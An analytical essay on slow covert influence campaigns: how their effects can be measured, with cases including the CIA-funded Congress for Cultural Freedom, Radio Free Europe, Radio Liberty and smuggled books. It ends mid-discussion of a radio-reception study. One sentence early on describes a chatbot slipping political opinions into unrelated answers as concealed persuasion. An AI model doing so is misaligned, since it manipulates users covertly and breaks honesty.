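# Slow covert campaigns to shape culture: how well they worked, and whether AI could run them

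## What counts as a slow covert campaign, and how its effects can be measured

A covert campaign is an organised effort to influence people who do not know who is behind it or what it is for. States have used such methods since written records began, and companies have used them too. Most of the famous examples had an immediate aim, such as a coup, an election result or a headline. But some sponsors spent years, and in a few cases decades, trying to change what large numbers of people believed, admired or took for granted. Historians and social scientists have since asked whether these slow campaigns worked. The question is practical again because AI systems that write fluently and talk to millions of people could make such campaigns cheaper to run and harder to detect.

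### What makes a campaign slow and covert

A slow covert campaign works for years to change a set of beliefs, tastes or institutions, rather than one vote or one news story. The people it targets do not know its sponsor or purpose. Often it aims to change a norm, a shared expectation about what people in a group should do or think. This definition excludes a forged letter that appears a week before polling day, because it is not slow. It also excludes a state broadcaster that identifies itself on air, even if it runs for years, and any change of taste that nobody organised, however large.

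American law defines covert action more narrowly, as activity by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without its role becoming apparent (Congressional Research Service, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, 2018). That definition excludes companies and governments working on their own citizens. *A Matter of Trust* (Warner, 2019), published in the CIA's journal, draws a distinction that is more useful here. An activity is covert if people can see its effects but not its origin, sponsorship or purpose, and clandestine if the effects are hidden too. A planted newspaper article is covert, because it is meant to be read. A norm that shifts too gradually for anyone to notice would be closer to clandestine, and it is much harder to study because no visible event prompts anyone to investigate.

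A sponsor can conceal its identity, its aim, or the message itself. The usual way to conceal identity is a front organisation, which looks independent but takes secret money or direction. The CIA used one when it funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals. It also secretly backed some of the radio stations that broadcast across the Iron Curtain and some of the books smuggled through it. Soviet intelligence concealed its role in the story that the United States had created AIDS, while spreading the story as widely as it could. A sponsor can also be open about its identity but hide its aim. For example, a company may put its name to a research programme without disclosing that it wants to create doubt rather than find answers. When the message is concealed, people don't recognise it as persuasion. The tobacco industry, which also disguised its role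 in science, paid for cigarettes to appear in films, where audiences saw a character smoking rather than an advertisement. A chatbot that slips a political opinion into an answer about something else works in the same way. One open programme, an economics course for American judges, provides a benchmark for what persuasion can do with little or no secrecy.

### Reach is not effect

A campaign's reach is the number of people who encountered its message, and its effect is how much the message changed their beliefs or behavior. Sponsors tend to report reach because copies printed, estimated listeners and page views are easy to count. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations*, point out that a person may see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. They cite a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments on American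 election campaigns, conducted by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. In general elections, where campaigns reach many people, the best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was close to zero.

The same gap appears in *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, a study of Russian operations by Cardiff University researchers for CREST, a British centre for security research. The study separates effort, exposure and effect, and warns that most published figures on covert operations are reach and engagement counts borrowed from marketing, which automated accounts may inflate. Even a campaign with millions of views may have influenced nobody. But analysts who look for quick results may also miss effects that accumulate over years, a danger that Cardiff University's *Foreign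 state disinformation campaigns too complex to be understood* (2026) stresses. The researchers call these effects "chronic", as opposed to "acute" effects that follow a particular event, and consider them especially difficult to capture, so the measurement problem is worst for slow campaigns.

Sponsors' own assessments are not a reliable measure of a campaign's effects. In 2024 an anonymous source gave German and Estonian journalists some 3,000 files from the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor that ran Doppelganger, an operation that cloned the websites of well-known newspapers and planted false stories on the copies. *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024) describes a spreadsheet in the files that listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. Some of the agency's internal reports boasted of this exposure before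 giving any figures on what the agency had done. Rid, a historian of disinformation, says that Cold War operators also overstated their results and later admitted that they had done so for money and promotion.

Outsiders can make the same mistake. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concluded that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had turned Western countermeasures to its own advantage. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the record of a talk by the Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro, reports that the performance indicators Russian operatives use inflate their impact, and that there is little direct evidence of effects. Shapiro allowed that small, short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues, where people have presumably thought less about their views. Almost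 no one has studied operations in war zones.

### The missing comparison

An honest sponsor that surveys its audience still faces two problems. The first is self-selection, meaning that people tend to read and watch what they already agree with. Soviet citizens who tuned in to a foreign station almost certainly had different politics from those who didn't, before they first listened. The second is that culture changes even without a campaign, so measuring a campaign's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual.

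Researchers usually estimate what would have happened otherwise by using a comparison group. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of that year's economics prize, gives a familiar example. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in the early 1990s, many other things could also have affected employment there. David Card and Alan Krueger therefore compared the state's fast-food restaurants with those across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage had stayed the same, and found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees.

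Estimates of a campaign's effect can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A foreign ministry secretly pays for a magazine in one region for ten years, during which support for a certain policy there rises from 30 to 50 per cent. The ministry reports a rise of 20 points. But in a similar region where the magazine never circulated, support rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the same years, so the campaign caused 2 of the 20 points.

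Suppose that one person in five read the magazine, and that by the end 70 per cent of readers favour the policy, against 45 per cent of non-readers. A survey would show a gap of 25 points. If the magazine had no effect on non-readers, a 2-point rise across the region means a 10-point rise among readers. The other 15 points of the gap come from self-selection and would have existed without the magazine.

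Researchers would call the 2-point figure an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between everyone assigned to a treatment and everyone not assigned to it, whether or not they received it. The treatment here is living where the magazine circulated. This figure is normally smaller than the effect on people who took the message in, but it is better for judging what a campaign did to a society. Self-selection does not distort it, because the calculation ignores who chose to read.

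The invented comparison could still mismeasure the magazine's effect. If readers talked to friends in the other region, the difference between the regions would understate the effect. The two regions might also have been diverging for unrelated reasons. Both problems are more likely over ten years than over ten days.

### When terrain does the assigning

In a natural experiment, something close to chance decides who is exposed to a message. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used one to test whether West German television undermined communist rule in East Germany, which many scholars had taken for granted. The broadcasts were open rather than covert, but studying historical covert campaigns calls for the same method. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district. In a formerly classified survey of 3,564 East Germans, most of them young, 64 per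 cent of respondents in Dresden never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other districts.

A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference in support for the regime. The comparison based on terrain showed that television had raised support by roughly 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Discontented people probably watched more, which hid the effect in the direct comparison. Kern and Hainmueller think the entertainment programmes made life under communism more bearable.

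The result depends on Dresden being otherwise like the rest of the country, and several checks suggest that it was. The district resembled the others on two dozen social and economic measures and had voted much as they did in 1946, before television. East Germans also moved house so rarely that few could have left Dresden for a better signal. Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Experiments*, recommend this kind of search for rival explanations even when an effect is large and follows quickly, and it is more necessary when the effect is slow.

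The estimate applies only to people whose viewing depended on where they lived, about 62 per cent of the sample, so it must be scaled down to describe whole districts. About 98 per cent of respondents in the districts with a signal watched at least occasionally, against 32 per cent in Dresden, a difference of 66 points. Before any statistical adjustment, television increased attachment to East Germany by 0.22 points among people whose viewing depended on where they lived. Multiplying this by 0.66 gives an average effect across whole districts, known as the intention-to-treat effect, of about 0.14 points.

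Whether 0.14 or 0.22 of a point is a large effect depends on the scale and on how much people differ to begin with, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers are spread. When answers form a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. The same East German survey asked people how satisfied they were with their options for recreation, on a five-point scale. The SD was 1.10, and West German television raised satisfaction by 0.405 points, or 0.37 SD. On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 64th place from the bottom, while a shift of 0.1 SD would move them to about 54th.

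### Grades of evidence

The evidence on covert campaigns varies enormously in quality. From weakest to strongest, it falls into four grades.

| Grade | What it consists of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony and self-assessment | Memoirs, interviews, an agency's reports to its funders | The witnesses may gain from a story of success, and they cannot see the counterfactual |
| Correlation | Exposed people think differently from unexposed people, or opinion moved while the campaign ran | Self-selection, or some other cause of the change |
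| Natural experiment | Terrain, a border or an accident of timing decided who met the message | The groups may differ in other ways, or the message may spread from one to the other |
| Randomised trial | Researchers decide by lot who meets the message | Most trials are short, and they test a message rather than a campaign |

Archives are hard to place in this ranking because they are often better evidence of a campaign's effort than of its effect. A declassified budget or internal memo can prove that a campaign existed, who paid for it and what they wanted. But the best evidence of effect in the same archive is often the campaign's own assessment.

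There is strong evidence on effects, but it has gaps. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review of 82 studies from 1995 to 2020, all of which compared exposed people with unexposed people. The firmest findings concern either four to thirty years of exposure to newspapers, radio and television, or a few days of exposure on social media. Both can measurably change beliefs or behaviour. No study covered weeks or months, and the short studies often lacked the follow-up needed to see whether an effect lasted. Only one study tested whether a foreign government had used social media to sway voters in a democratic election. It looked at Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016 and found no effect on the beliefs of American Twitter users.

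The findings on long exposure suggest that slow campaigns can work, but they may not apply to covert ones. Several of the studies concern Fox News, Russian television in Ukraine or Nazi radio, whose audiences could generally tell who was speaking to them. These studies do not establish that long exposure works when the source is hidden, or that hiding the source adds anything.

### Did it work, and did secrecy help?

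Whether a campaign changed anything measurable and whether hiding its sponsor helped are separate questions, and a campaign can succeed on one and fail on the other. Answering the second requires comparing the same message with and without its sponsor's name attached, which historical cases seldom allow. Bateman and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Taiwan, a field experiment in which exposure to Chinese-backed television made people more likely to vote for candidates China endorsed. It backfired among people who already disliked China or who associated the outlet with the Chinese government. For that audience, at least, hiding the sponsor would have helped.

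Secrecy also has drawbacks. Warner argues that covert action has to stay small to stay secret, and that when it is exposed its sponsors get "the worst of both worlds: failure and notoriety." Warner says the secret usually has to last only until the mission is over, but a campaign to change a culture has no clear end, so its sponsor may have to keep the secret for decades. William Colby, a former CIA director cited by the Congressional Research Service, thought officials should assume that the American role in any covert action would eventually become public. Warner suspects that the internet is loosening the limit on size, because it makes anonymity easy and lets an operation reach very large numbers of people almost at once.

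## The CIA's secret funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1950–1967

The Congress for Cultural Freedom was a Paris-based association of anti-communist writers, scholars and artists. From 1950 to 1966 the CIA secretly supplied most of its money. Pullin (2013), in *The Culture of Funding Culture*, calls it the largest and longest of the agency's covert operations. The Congress set out to influence a small number of intellectuals in Western Europe, and later in Asia, Africa and Latin America, who admired the Soviet Union or refused to take sides. Historians can now describe in some detail how the operation worked, but they still disagree about what it achieved.

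The fullest official account is Warner's (1999) *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups*, a secret history that the US government declassified in 2023 with many passages blacked out. Warner was then on the CIA's history staff. Kamen (2011), in *The Demise of the Congress for Cultural Freedom*, warns that Warner's published article on the subject deliberately omits things and aims to defend the agency.

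### From a Berlin rally to a Paris secretariat

The Congress began as a response to Soviet propaganda. In March 1949 about 800 writers and artists gathered at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York for a peace conference promoted by the Cominform, Moscow's organisation for coordinating communist parties. Sidney Hook, a philosopher and former communist, formed a group that asked the Soviet delegates embarrassing questions and held a rival rally. Officers at the CIA's new covert action arm, the Office of Policy Coordination, read the press coverage and wondered how they could use such a group.

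The CIA's first attempt failed. According to Warner's *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, it secretly paid delegates' travel costs to a counter-conference in Paris in April 1949, but many of the guests were neutralists who barely concealed their anti-Americanism. Frank Wisner, who headed the CIA's covert operations office, worried that a permanent body under such leaders would become a "nuts folly of miscellaneous goats and monkeys".

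West Berlin, which had just survived a Soviet blockade, suited the purpose better. Ruth Fischer, a former leader of the German Communist Party, and Melvin Lasky, an American journalist, were already planning an anti-communist congress there. Michael Josselson, a CIA officer who had come to Berlin with the US Army, reworked their plan to make the event cultural rather than political. Wisner approved it in April 1950, with a proposed budget of $50,000. The Congress opened on 26 June, the day after North Korea invaded the South. Almost 200 delegates attended, and 15,000 Berliners cheered at the closing rally. That November the steering committee made the organisation permanent, and Josselson ran its secretariat for the next 16 years.

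The CIA hoped to win over the non-communist left, meaning socialists and liberals who opposed Soviet communism or might come to oppose it. Conservatives were less useful in Europe because, as Scionti (2015) explains in *Not Our Kind of Anti-Communists*, right-wing anti-communists there were often tainted by fascism or collaboration with the Nazis. Backing socialists also gave the CIA a reason to hide its role from Americans, since senators hostile to socialism were unlikely to vote public money for European socialists. In Persuasion's *The Long War of Ideas*, David Lowe retells a story about one such senator, the Republican leader William Knowland, who refused to consider letting a former socialist prime minister of Belgium into the country even to give advice.

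### What the money bought

The CIA sent the money through foundations, some genuine and others dummies. The Congress's ostensible patron was the Farfield Foundation, whose public face was a rich man, Julius Fleischmann. The CIA history quotes Irving Kristol, an American co-editor of the Congress's London magazine, *Encounter*, who had met the trustees at a cocktail party. He could see that they were "fearfully rich" and found it quite plausible that they were covering the magazine's deficit of about $40,000 a year. The foundation also supported a Shakespeare festival in Connecticut, which made it look like an ordinary charity.

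The full cost remains secret because censors blacked out the total in Warner's history. Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division in charge, put the cost at about $900,000 a year, according to Spartacus Educational's *Thomas Braden*. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* puts it at more than $1 million a year for the 1960s. The size of the network is also uncertain. Writers often repeat the claim in an encyclopaedia article, *Congress for Cultural Freedom*, that the Congress was active in 35 countries and had more than 20 magazines. The CIA history lists member committees in 19 countries in June 1960, with six major journals and ten associated ones.

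*Encounter*, first published in October 1953, was the best known of the magazines. Its sales had reached 16,000 by 1958, according to Lobster, in a market where several older British literary magazines had closed. The French magazine, *Preuves*, printed about 10,000 copies in 1953 and had nearly 1,500 subscribers. By comparison, the *New Statesman*, a left-wing weekly that Hook wanted *Encounter* to take on, had a circulation of 85,000 around 1950, according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (1999).

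Small circulations matter less when the target is a few thousand professors, editors and novelists, as the Congress's own officers argued. They also said that the press quoted *Preuves* more than any other French-language magazine, though this measures the magazine's reach rather than its effect.

The Congress also held concerts and conferences. At a festival in Paris in 1952, audiences heard music by Prokofiev and Shostakovich that Stalin had banned, and one critic called the event "an extremely popular fiasco". A conference in Milan in 1955 popularised the "end of ideology", the idea that Western countries had exhausted their grand political doctrines and would now progress through science and technical expertise.

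### How far the CIA called the tune

As far as anyone has found, the CIA rarely told the magazines what to print. *Encounter* published about 2,000 articles and reviews while the CIA funded it. Troy (2002), reviewing Frances Stonor Saunders's book *The Cultural Cold War* in the CIA's journal, points out that Saunders could cite only two cases in which the agency may have blocked an article. Troy considers both doubtful.

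Josselson even tolerated criticism of the United States. In 1953 the Congress asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom an American court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Josselson reckoned that such appeals did no harm and made the Congress look honest to the people it wanted to reach. *Preuves* condemned racial injustice in the American South in its first issue and later criticised Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists, though in the early 1950s it generally supported American foreign policy. In Italy the novelist Ignazio Silone resisted the idea of a Congress magazine for years. He and the critic Nicola Chiaromonte launched *Tempo Presente* in 1956, but kept the Congress's name off it against Josselson's advice.

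In *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free*, O'Brien answered the defence that nobody censored the editors by arguing that an editor hand-picked by the CIA would print what the agency wanted without any pressure. Braden had said publicly that one of *Encounter*'s editors was an agent. On this view, the sponsor exerts its influence when it decides whom to fund, so a lack of later interference proves very little.

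The secret was also poorly kept, and for some people around the Congress it was mostly an excuse not to ask. By late 1953 people in England took American sponsorship of *Encounter* for granted, according to a note in the CIA history. Norman Podhoretz, a candidate for an editor's job there in 1958, recalled that everyone had heard the rumours and that the truth might not have put him off. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited the Congress's journal on Soviet affairs, did not know, "nor did I try very hard to find out".

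### The exposure of 1966–67

In April 1966 the *New York Times* reported, in a series on the CIA, that the agency had supported the Congress and *Encounter*. Four prominent Americans, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the diplomat George Kennan, wrote to the paper to vouch for the Congress's independence. The Ford Foundation agreed to take over the funding, and the CIA cut its ties that September.

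Press reports soon discredited the denials. In February 1967 *Ramparts*, a New Left magazine, revealed that the CIA had been funding the National Student Association, an American student organization. The magazine's report mentioned the Congress only in passing, but reporters soon traced the same network of foundations to Farfield. In May, Braden's article "I'm Glad the CIA Is 'Immoral'" disclosed that the CIA had placed agents in the Congress's secretariat and at *Encounter*.

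Some of the worst consequences fell on editors far from Paris and Washington. The Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of a Congress-affiliated journal as "a CIA agent", and somebody firebombed the house of another affiliated editor in Japan. *The Congress For Cultural Freedom’s Ultimate Failure*, a New Republic review of a book by the historian Patrick Iber, reports that news of the CIA funding discredited *Mundo Nuevo* in Latin America. The new Congress magazine had published early work by Gabriel García Márquez and Mario Vargas Llosa. Warner's conclusion in the CIA history that no prominent figure in the Congress suffered much real harm may be true of the famous names in Paris, London and New York, but it overlooks the people who were most exposed.

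*Encounter* survived until 1990. The poet Stephen Spender, one of its founders, resigned, but Lasky, by then also an editor, stayed. Lasky later admitted that he had known about the CIA money long before, according to The Common Reader's *Stephen Spender and the CIA*. Josselson resigned from the Congress, which changed its name to the International Association for Cultural Freedom and withered after the Ford Foundation's money ran out at the end of 1972.

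The Congress might have declined even if its CIA funding had never been exposed. Kamen argues that the Vietnam War, the New Left and the radical turn of the civil rights movement had already broken the liberal consensus that held it together. The article in Lobster dates the decline even earlier, and describes the Congress of the 1960s as an "expensive white elephant".

### Who says it worked, and on what evidence

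Many claims of success come from people with a stake in the operation. CIA officers had to justify the project every year, and in the request for fiscal 1955 they reported "notable success" in drawing intellectuals into the battle against communism. The Congress also took credit for reducing neutralism among Japanese intellectuals, after it helped to send John Steinbeck, Ralph Ellison and other American writers to a conference in Tokyo in 1957. A Japanese journalist said the visit was worth ten years of official American information work. But Soviet troops had invaded Hungary less than a year before, which gave Japanese intellectuals a separate reason to distrust Moscow.

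In the CIA history, Warner's verdict on the Congress is that it "seems positive". The main reason given is that by 1967 few serious observers believed communism had advanced culture, and that the Congress "merits some credit" for this change. This is correlation at best, and there were other causes. Troy notes, for example, that Jean-Paul Sartre, one of the most famous intellectuals on the other side, denounced the Soviet Union after it invaded Hungary.

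Peter Coleman, who wrote the first full book on the Congress in 1989, also judged it a success in the contest for postwar opinion. Coleman had edited *Quadrant*, its Australian magazine, and Kamen calls the book largely a defense of the Congress. Laqueur, also an insider, claims that Congress publications circulated secretly in the Soviet Union and were especially influential in Poland. The CIA was also paying for radio broadcasts and smuggled books aimed at the same region, so even if Polish opinion did change, it would be hard to credit the Congress.

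Saunders, whose book came out in Britain in 1999, agrees that the operation mattered but thinks it did harm. She describes a vast secret propaganda programme that interfered with "the natural procedures of intellectual enquiry". Her complaint has some merit even if no reader changed sides, because readers could not know why some writers had platforms and others did not. But it is weak evidence that the programme affected beliefs. Troy objects that Saunders names nobody whose intellectual growth suffered and does not try to assess the results. Troy offers an informed guess that two American trade union organisers, Irving Brown and Jay Lovestone, won over more Western Europeans than all the articles in *Encounter*, and that Soviet conduct did more than any Western propaganda.

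Other historians have looked at what the recipients did with the money. Aronova (2012) describes a shift in the field from asking who paid to asking what ideas the funding produced. Hugh Wilford, whom Scionti quotes, concluded that the CIA may have tried to call the tune but "the piper did not always play it". Iber found an example in Cuba, where members of the Congress's association helped Fidel Castro while the US government was backing the dictator he later overthrew. One member edited the courtroom speech that made Castro a leader of the opposition, and another smuggled a *New York Times* reporter into the mountains to interview him.

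These historians work from letters, minutes and the magazines themselves. These sources make it seem unlikely that Washington controlled the network from day to day, but they don't measure what readers believed. No study appears to isolate an effect of the Congress on anyone's beliefs.

### Where it took hold and where it did not

Comparing countries seems an obviously better way to judge the Congress's influence, because its fortunes varied so much between them. In Britain, *Encounter* had a steady readership of moderate social democrats. *Preuves* had no such base in France, where Marxism was strong among intellectuals. In the early 1950s, reading the magazine openly at the École Normale Supérieure, an elite Paris college, counted as an act of defiance. Even in 1956, one of the Congress's leaders reported that many admirers would praise it only in private. The French historians Pascal Ory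 and Jean-François Sirinelli judged it a "strategic failure". Scionti counts both *Preuves* and *Tempo Presente* among the Congress's successes, but bases this on their standing among intellectuals, not on evidence that they converted anyone.

In Denmark the problem was the local partner, Arne Sejr, a former resistance leader who founded the branch in 1953 as part of the Firm, his private anti-communist intelligence network. According to *The Congress for Cultural Freedom in Denmark*, Sejr cared about political propaganda and did not understand the Congress's cultural methods. Headquarters paid little attention until 1957, when a Danish employee of the Paris office set out to reform the branch. Dutch intellectuals hardly took part in the Congress, and every attempt to found a Dutch branch failed. *The Absent Dutch* suggests several reasons, including Dutch writers' lack of a strong tradition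 of political engagement and mixed feelings about American culture.

The other cases lack a comparison group, and the Netherlands makes a poor one because the habits and attitudes that kept Dutch writers away from the Congress probably also affected what they thought of communism. A difference between the Netherlands and other countries, or the lack of one, would therefore have more than one possible explanation. The Danish and Dutch cases do support the narrower conclusion that money and organisation could not produce a lively branch where local intellectuals had little use for one.

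### Did the CIA make abstract expressionism?

The most famous claim about the Congress is that the CIA used it to promote abstract expressionism, the style of Jackson Pollock, which came to prominence in New York after the Second World War. In a 1995 *Independent* article, *Modern art was CIA 'weapon'*, Saunders wrote that the Congress had given the CIA an ideal front for doing this. *Did CIA Invent Abstract Expressionism* (2020) sets out the reasoning. The CIA is known to have funded culture as part of its propaganda war, and it did so on a "long leash", through bodies such as the Congress. Saunders concluded that the CIA had fostered the style around the world for more than 20 years.

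Part of the evidence for this is an interview that a former CIA officer gave decades later. There is also a little financial evidence. New York's Museum of Modern Art sent an exhibition called *The New American Painting* around large European cities in 1958 and 1959. According to *Is Modern Art Just an Elaborate CIA Spy Operation?*, an article on the popular spy website Spyscape, London's Tate Gallery could not afford to host it, so the Farfield Foundation provided money. If so, CIA money helped the exhibition reach one more city.

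That falls well short of making an artistic movement succeed. The museum was already touring American painters in 1953, and it bought much of their work. Yet the larger claim has spread as settled fact. Guggenheim Bilbao's *La CIA y el expresionismo abstracto* says on the museum's website that the CIA turned the artists into a propaganda weapon and subsidised them without their knowledge. The legible parts of Warner's chapter on the Congress cover magazines, conferences and concerts but don't mention abstract expressionism, though the blacked-out parts might. None of these accounts estimates how the painters would have fared without the CIA. The agency may have helped Pollock's reputation, but nobody has shown how much, or that it helped more than a little.

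### Paying for voices and changing minds

The archives show that the CIA kept existing voices in print and gave them a much larger audience. Hook had founded a Committee for Cultural Freedom in 1939, eight years before the CIA existed. Silone and the novelist Arthur Koestler had broken with communism before the Congress first met. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who took part in the Congress, defended the subsidies on the ground that they helped such groups "do better what they were doing anyway". The British historian David Caute also thought that CIA money was not the cause of *Encounter*'s politics. This is a good defence against the charge of corruption, but it also means that the Congress did not convert its best-known contributors.

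A subsidy can shift readers' opinions without changing any writer's views, by determining which magazines survive and which opinions seem respectable. The American magazine *Partisan Review* was on the same side, but it had its own London edition, so it resented the competition when *Encounter* appeared. No other sponsor was ready to fund the Congress. Hook asked the Ford Foundation for money a few months after the Berlin meeting and got none. Without the CIA, the Congress would almost certainly have been far smaller, but the surviving evidence cannot show how many readers would then have thought differently about the Soviet Union.

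It is almost as hard to say whether secrecy helped. In France, the mere suspicion of American money hurt *Preuves*, so an open government grant would probably have hurt it more. But Hook later called the secret funding a serious political mistake because disclosure was inevitable, and thought the Congress should have made do with less money. Open private funding had drawbacks too. After the Ford Foundation took over the funding, its leaders disliked the criticism of the Vietnam War in *Preuves*, and the magazine's editor, François Bondy, lost his job.

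## Western radio and smuggled books behind the Iron Curtain

The Congress for Cultural Freedom tried to influence intellectuals who could mostly read what they liked. To reach people who could not, the CIA secretly financed Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty until the early 1970s and sent books across the Iron Curtain from 1956 to 1991. Many politicians and scholars credit Western broadcasts with helping to end communist rule. That claim is easier to test than any claim about the Congress, because reception of Western signals depended partly on hills and the upper atmosphere. Two studies have used this chance variation in reception, and their findings conflict.

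### Two stations and their hidden sponsor

Radio Free Europe began broadcasting to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania in 1950, and Radio Liberty to the Soviet Union in 1953. Voice of America was openly the US government's station, but these two were meant to sound like the home stations their listeners would have had without censorship. They broadcast in local languages and covered local news. Exiles were central to the project from the start. According to a conference report from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the committee behind Radio Free Europe was largely a way to look after East European politicians stranded abroad by the Soviet occupation, who needed a livelihood, preferably one that helped their countries.

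For some years the sponsors hadn't settled on what they wanted listeners to do. Semelin (2015), in *Freedom Over the Airwaves*, a broadly sympathetic history of the Western stations, finds that Radio Free Europe only decided in 1956–57 to support gradual change rather than violent revolt, by which time Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising. Semelin adds that managers and staff often knew little about the countries they were broadcasting to. So the station came to the slow campaign that people remember, decades of patient factual news, partly by trying a faster one first.

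The cover lasted about 20 years. When the CIA's role came out in the early 1970s, both stations faced closure. A commission set up by Congress investigated, and the stations survived as independent bodies that Congress funded openly. They merged in 1976 as RFE/RL.

### Ten million books

The CIA kept control of the book programme for two decades longer. The programme ran from July 1956 to September 1991, according to *The CIA Book Club* (Robarge, 2025), a review by the CIA's chief historian of the British journalist Charlie English's book of the same name. It started badly, with leaflets dropped from balloons, scattershot mailings and propaganda by quarrelsome émigré groups. Later the agency worked through front companies and established publishers in the United States and Europe, which printed some titles but more often bought and distributed existing books that communist governments did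 not want people to read.

According to the Irish Examiner's *Author interview* with English, George Minden ran the operation from Manhattan, and its intended readers were intellectuals and professionals. Couriers hid the books in trucks, yachts, trains and luggage. Kirkus Reviews describes a copy of George Orwell's *1984* disguised as a technical manual, with computer scientists on the cover. It had come to Poland from Paris, where the CIA-funded books were collected before going east. Polish readers shared such books through a secret lending system.

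Robarge puts the total at "as many as" 10 million volumes. Random House, the publisher of English's *The CIA Book Club*, gives 10 million without that qualification, while the Irish Examiner's 10 million includes magazines. Even the full figure comes to about 285,000 a year, for a region of several hundred million people. It is also hard to estimate the number of readers from the number of copies, because lending and underground reprinting by dissidents would have multiplied the readership, but some copies must have gone unread or ended up with the police.

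Evidence that the books changed anyone's mind is mostly testimony. English quotes the Polish dissident Adam Michnik, in a passage that Mal Warwick on Books reproduces, as saying "I am convinced it was books that were victorious in the fight." Michnik knew the Polish opposition from the inside, so he is a good witness to what dissidents read and valued, but a less good one to what everyone else in Poland would have thought without the books. Random House says that illicit literature became so common in Poland by the late 1980s that censorship broke down, and that the Iron Curtain "soon followed". A failing economy, a mass trade union movement and a new Soviet leader also preceded the collapse, so the timing alone doesn't show that the books caused it.

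The publisher also says that the books circulated among "circles of like-minded readers". This means the readers were self-selected, which the publisher had every reason to play down. A banned book can still help a person who already rejects the regime, for example by supplying arguments or making that person feel less alone, but it hasn't converted them. The programme may have sustained an opposition that later mattered a great deal, but nobody has found a way to measure that.

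### Estimating an audience from its travellers

Radio Liberty could not send interviewers into the Soviet Union. Wilbur Schramm, a communications scholar at Stanford, wrote in 1962 that the conditions ruled out 95 per cent of the sophisticated research methods available in the West. The station's researchers instead interviewed Soviet citizens visiting the West. They eventually completed more than 51,000 of these interviews, plus over 15,000 with emigrants, according to *Under the Radar* (2022) by R. Eugene Parta, who ran the research for many years.

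People whom the Soviet state allowed to travel were not typical Soviet citizens, so the researchers had specialists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology develop computer simulations to estimate the wider audience. Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of the travellers have degrees, against 20 per cent of the urban population, and that 40 per cent of graduates listen to foreign radio, against 15 per cent of everyone else. The raw interviews would give an audience of 30 per cent, but weighting graduates by their share of the urban population would lower the estimate to 20 per cent.

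A correction like this can only adjust for traits that the interviewers recorded. If travellers were also more curious about the West than people with the same education who stayed home, or more careful about what they told interviewers, the estimate would still be wrong, and it's hard to say in which direction.

Parta estimates that about a third of urban adults in the Soviet Union, and about half of all adults in Eastern Europe, listened to Western radio after the 1950s. These figures cover every Western station, including the BBC and Voice of America, which were never covert. Radio Liberty's own audience was smaller, at about 7 per cent in 1980 and 10 per cent in 1985, according to the Hoover Institution. It stayed at that level until November 1988, when the Soviet Union stopped jamming the station with noise on the same frequencies. The audience then grew so fast that Radio Liberty had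 the largest weekly reach of any Western broadcaster to the country in 1989 and 1990.

Radio Liberty had a large audience in Moscow during the attempted coup of August 1991, when hardliners tried to remove the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In a survey of 1,000 Muscovites afterwards, 30 per cent had heard the station. That is a large share for a foreign broadcaster, but it reflects listening in the capital during a crisis, when people look for news wherever they can find it. The survey also doesn't show whether anyone who joined the crowds against the coup would have stayed at home without the broadcasts.

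None of these numbers can show that the broadcasts had an effect. More interviews would not have helped, because people chose whether to listen, and those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. Kern and Hainmueller raise this objection to the Radio Liberty interviews, and note that there was almost no research on the stations' effects. Radio Liberty's researchers also had an interest in the results. Parta writes that the station survived several attacks from officials and members of Congress because their department could show it had a sizeable and serious audience.

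In *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR*, Parta (2007) also argues from the behavior of the Soviet authorities, who attacked the stations in the press, jammed them, and made it a crime to spread information heard on them. This is good evidence that Soviet leaders thought the broadcasts were dangerous, but it doesn't show that they were right. The example of East Germany's leaders gives some reason to doubt it.

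### The ionosphere and the election of 1991

In June 1991 Boris Yeltsin beat the Communist candidates in Russia's first presidential election. In a 2016 MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays on political economy*, Garcia-Arenas tested whether Radio Liberty had helped him.

The test relies on shortwave radio's ability to travel by skywave, a route described in *Using Electromagnetic Signal Propagation Models for Radio and Television Broadcasts*. The transmitter sends waves upward, and layers of charged particles in the ionosphere, high in the atmosphere, reflect them back down a long way off. Those layers vary by place and time, so a station broadcasting from outside Russia came through well in some districts and badly in others. Garcia-Arenas used NASA's measurements of the ionosphere to estimate how available Radio Liberty was in each electoral district, then compared the estimates with the votes.

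Garcia-Arenas found that districts with better reception gave Yeltsin more votes and the Communists fewer. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, and survey evidence supported the findings.

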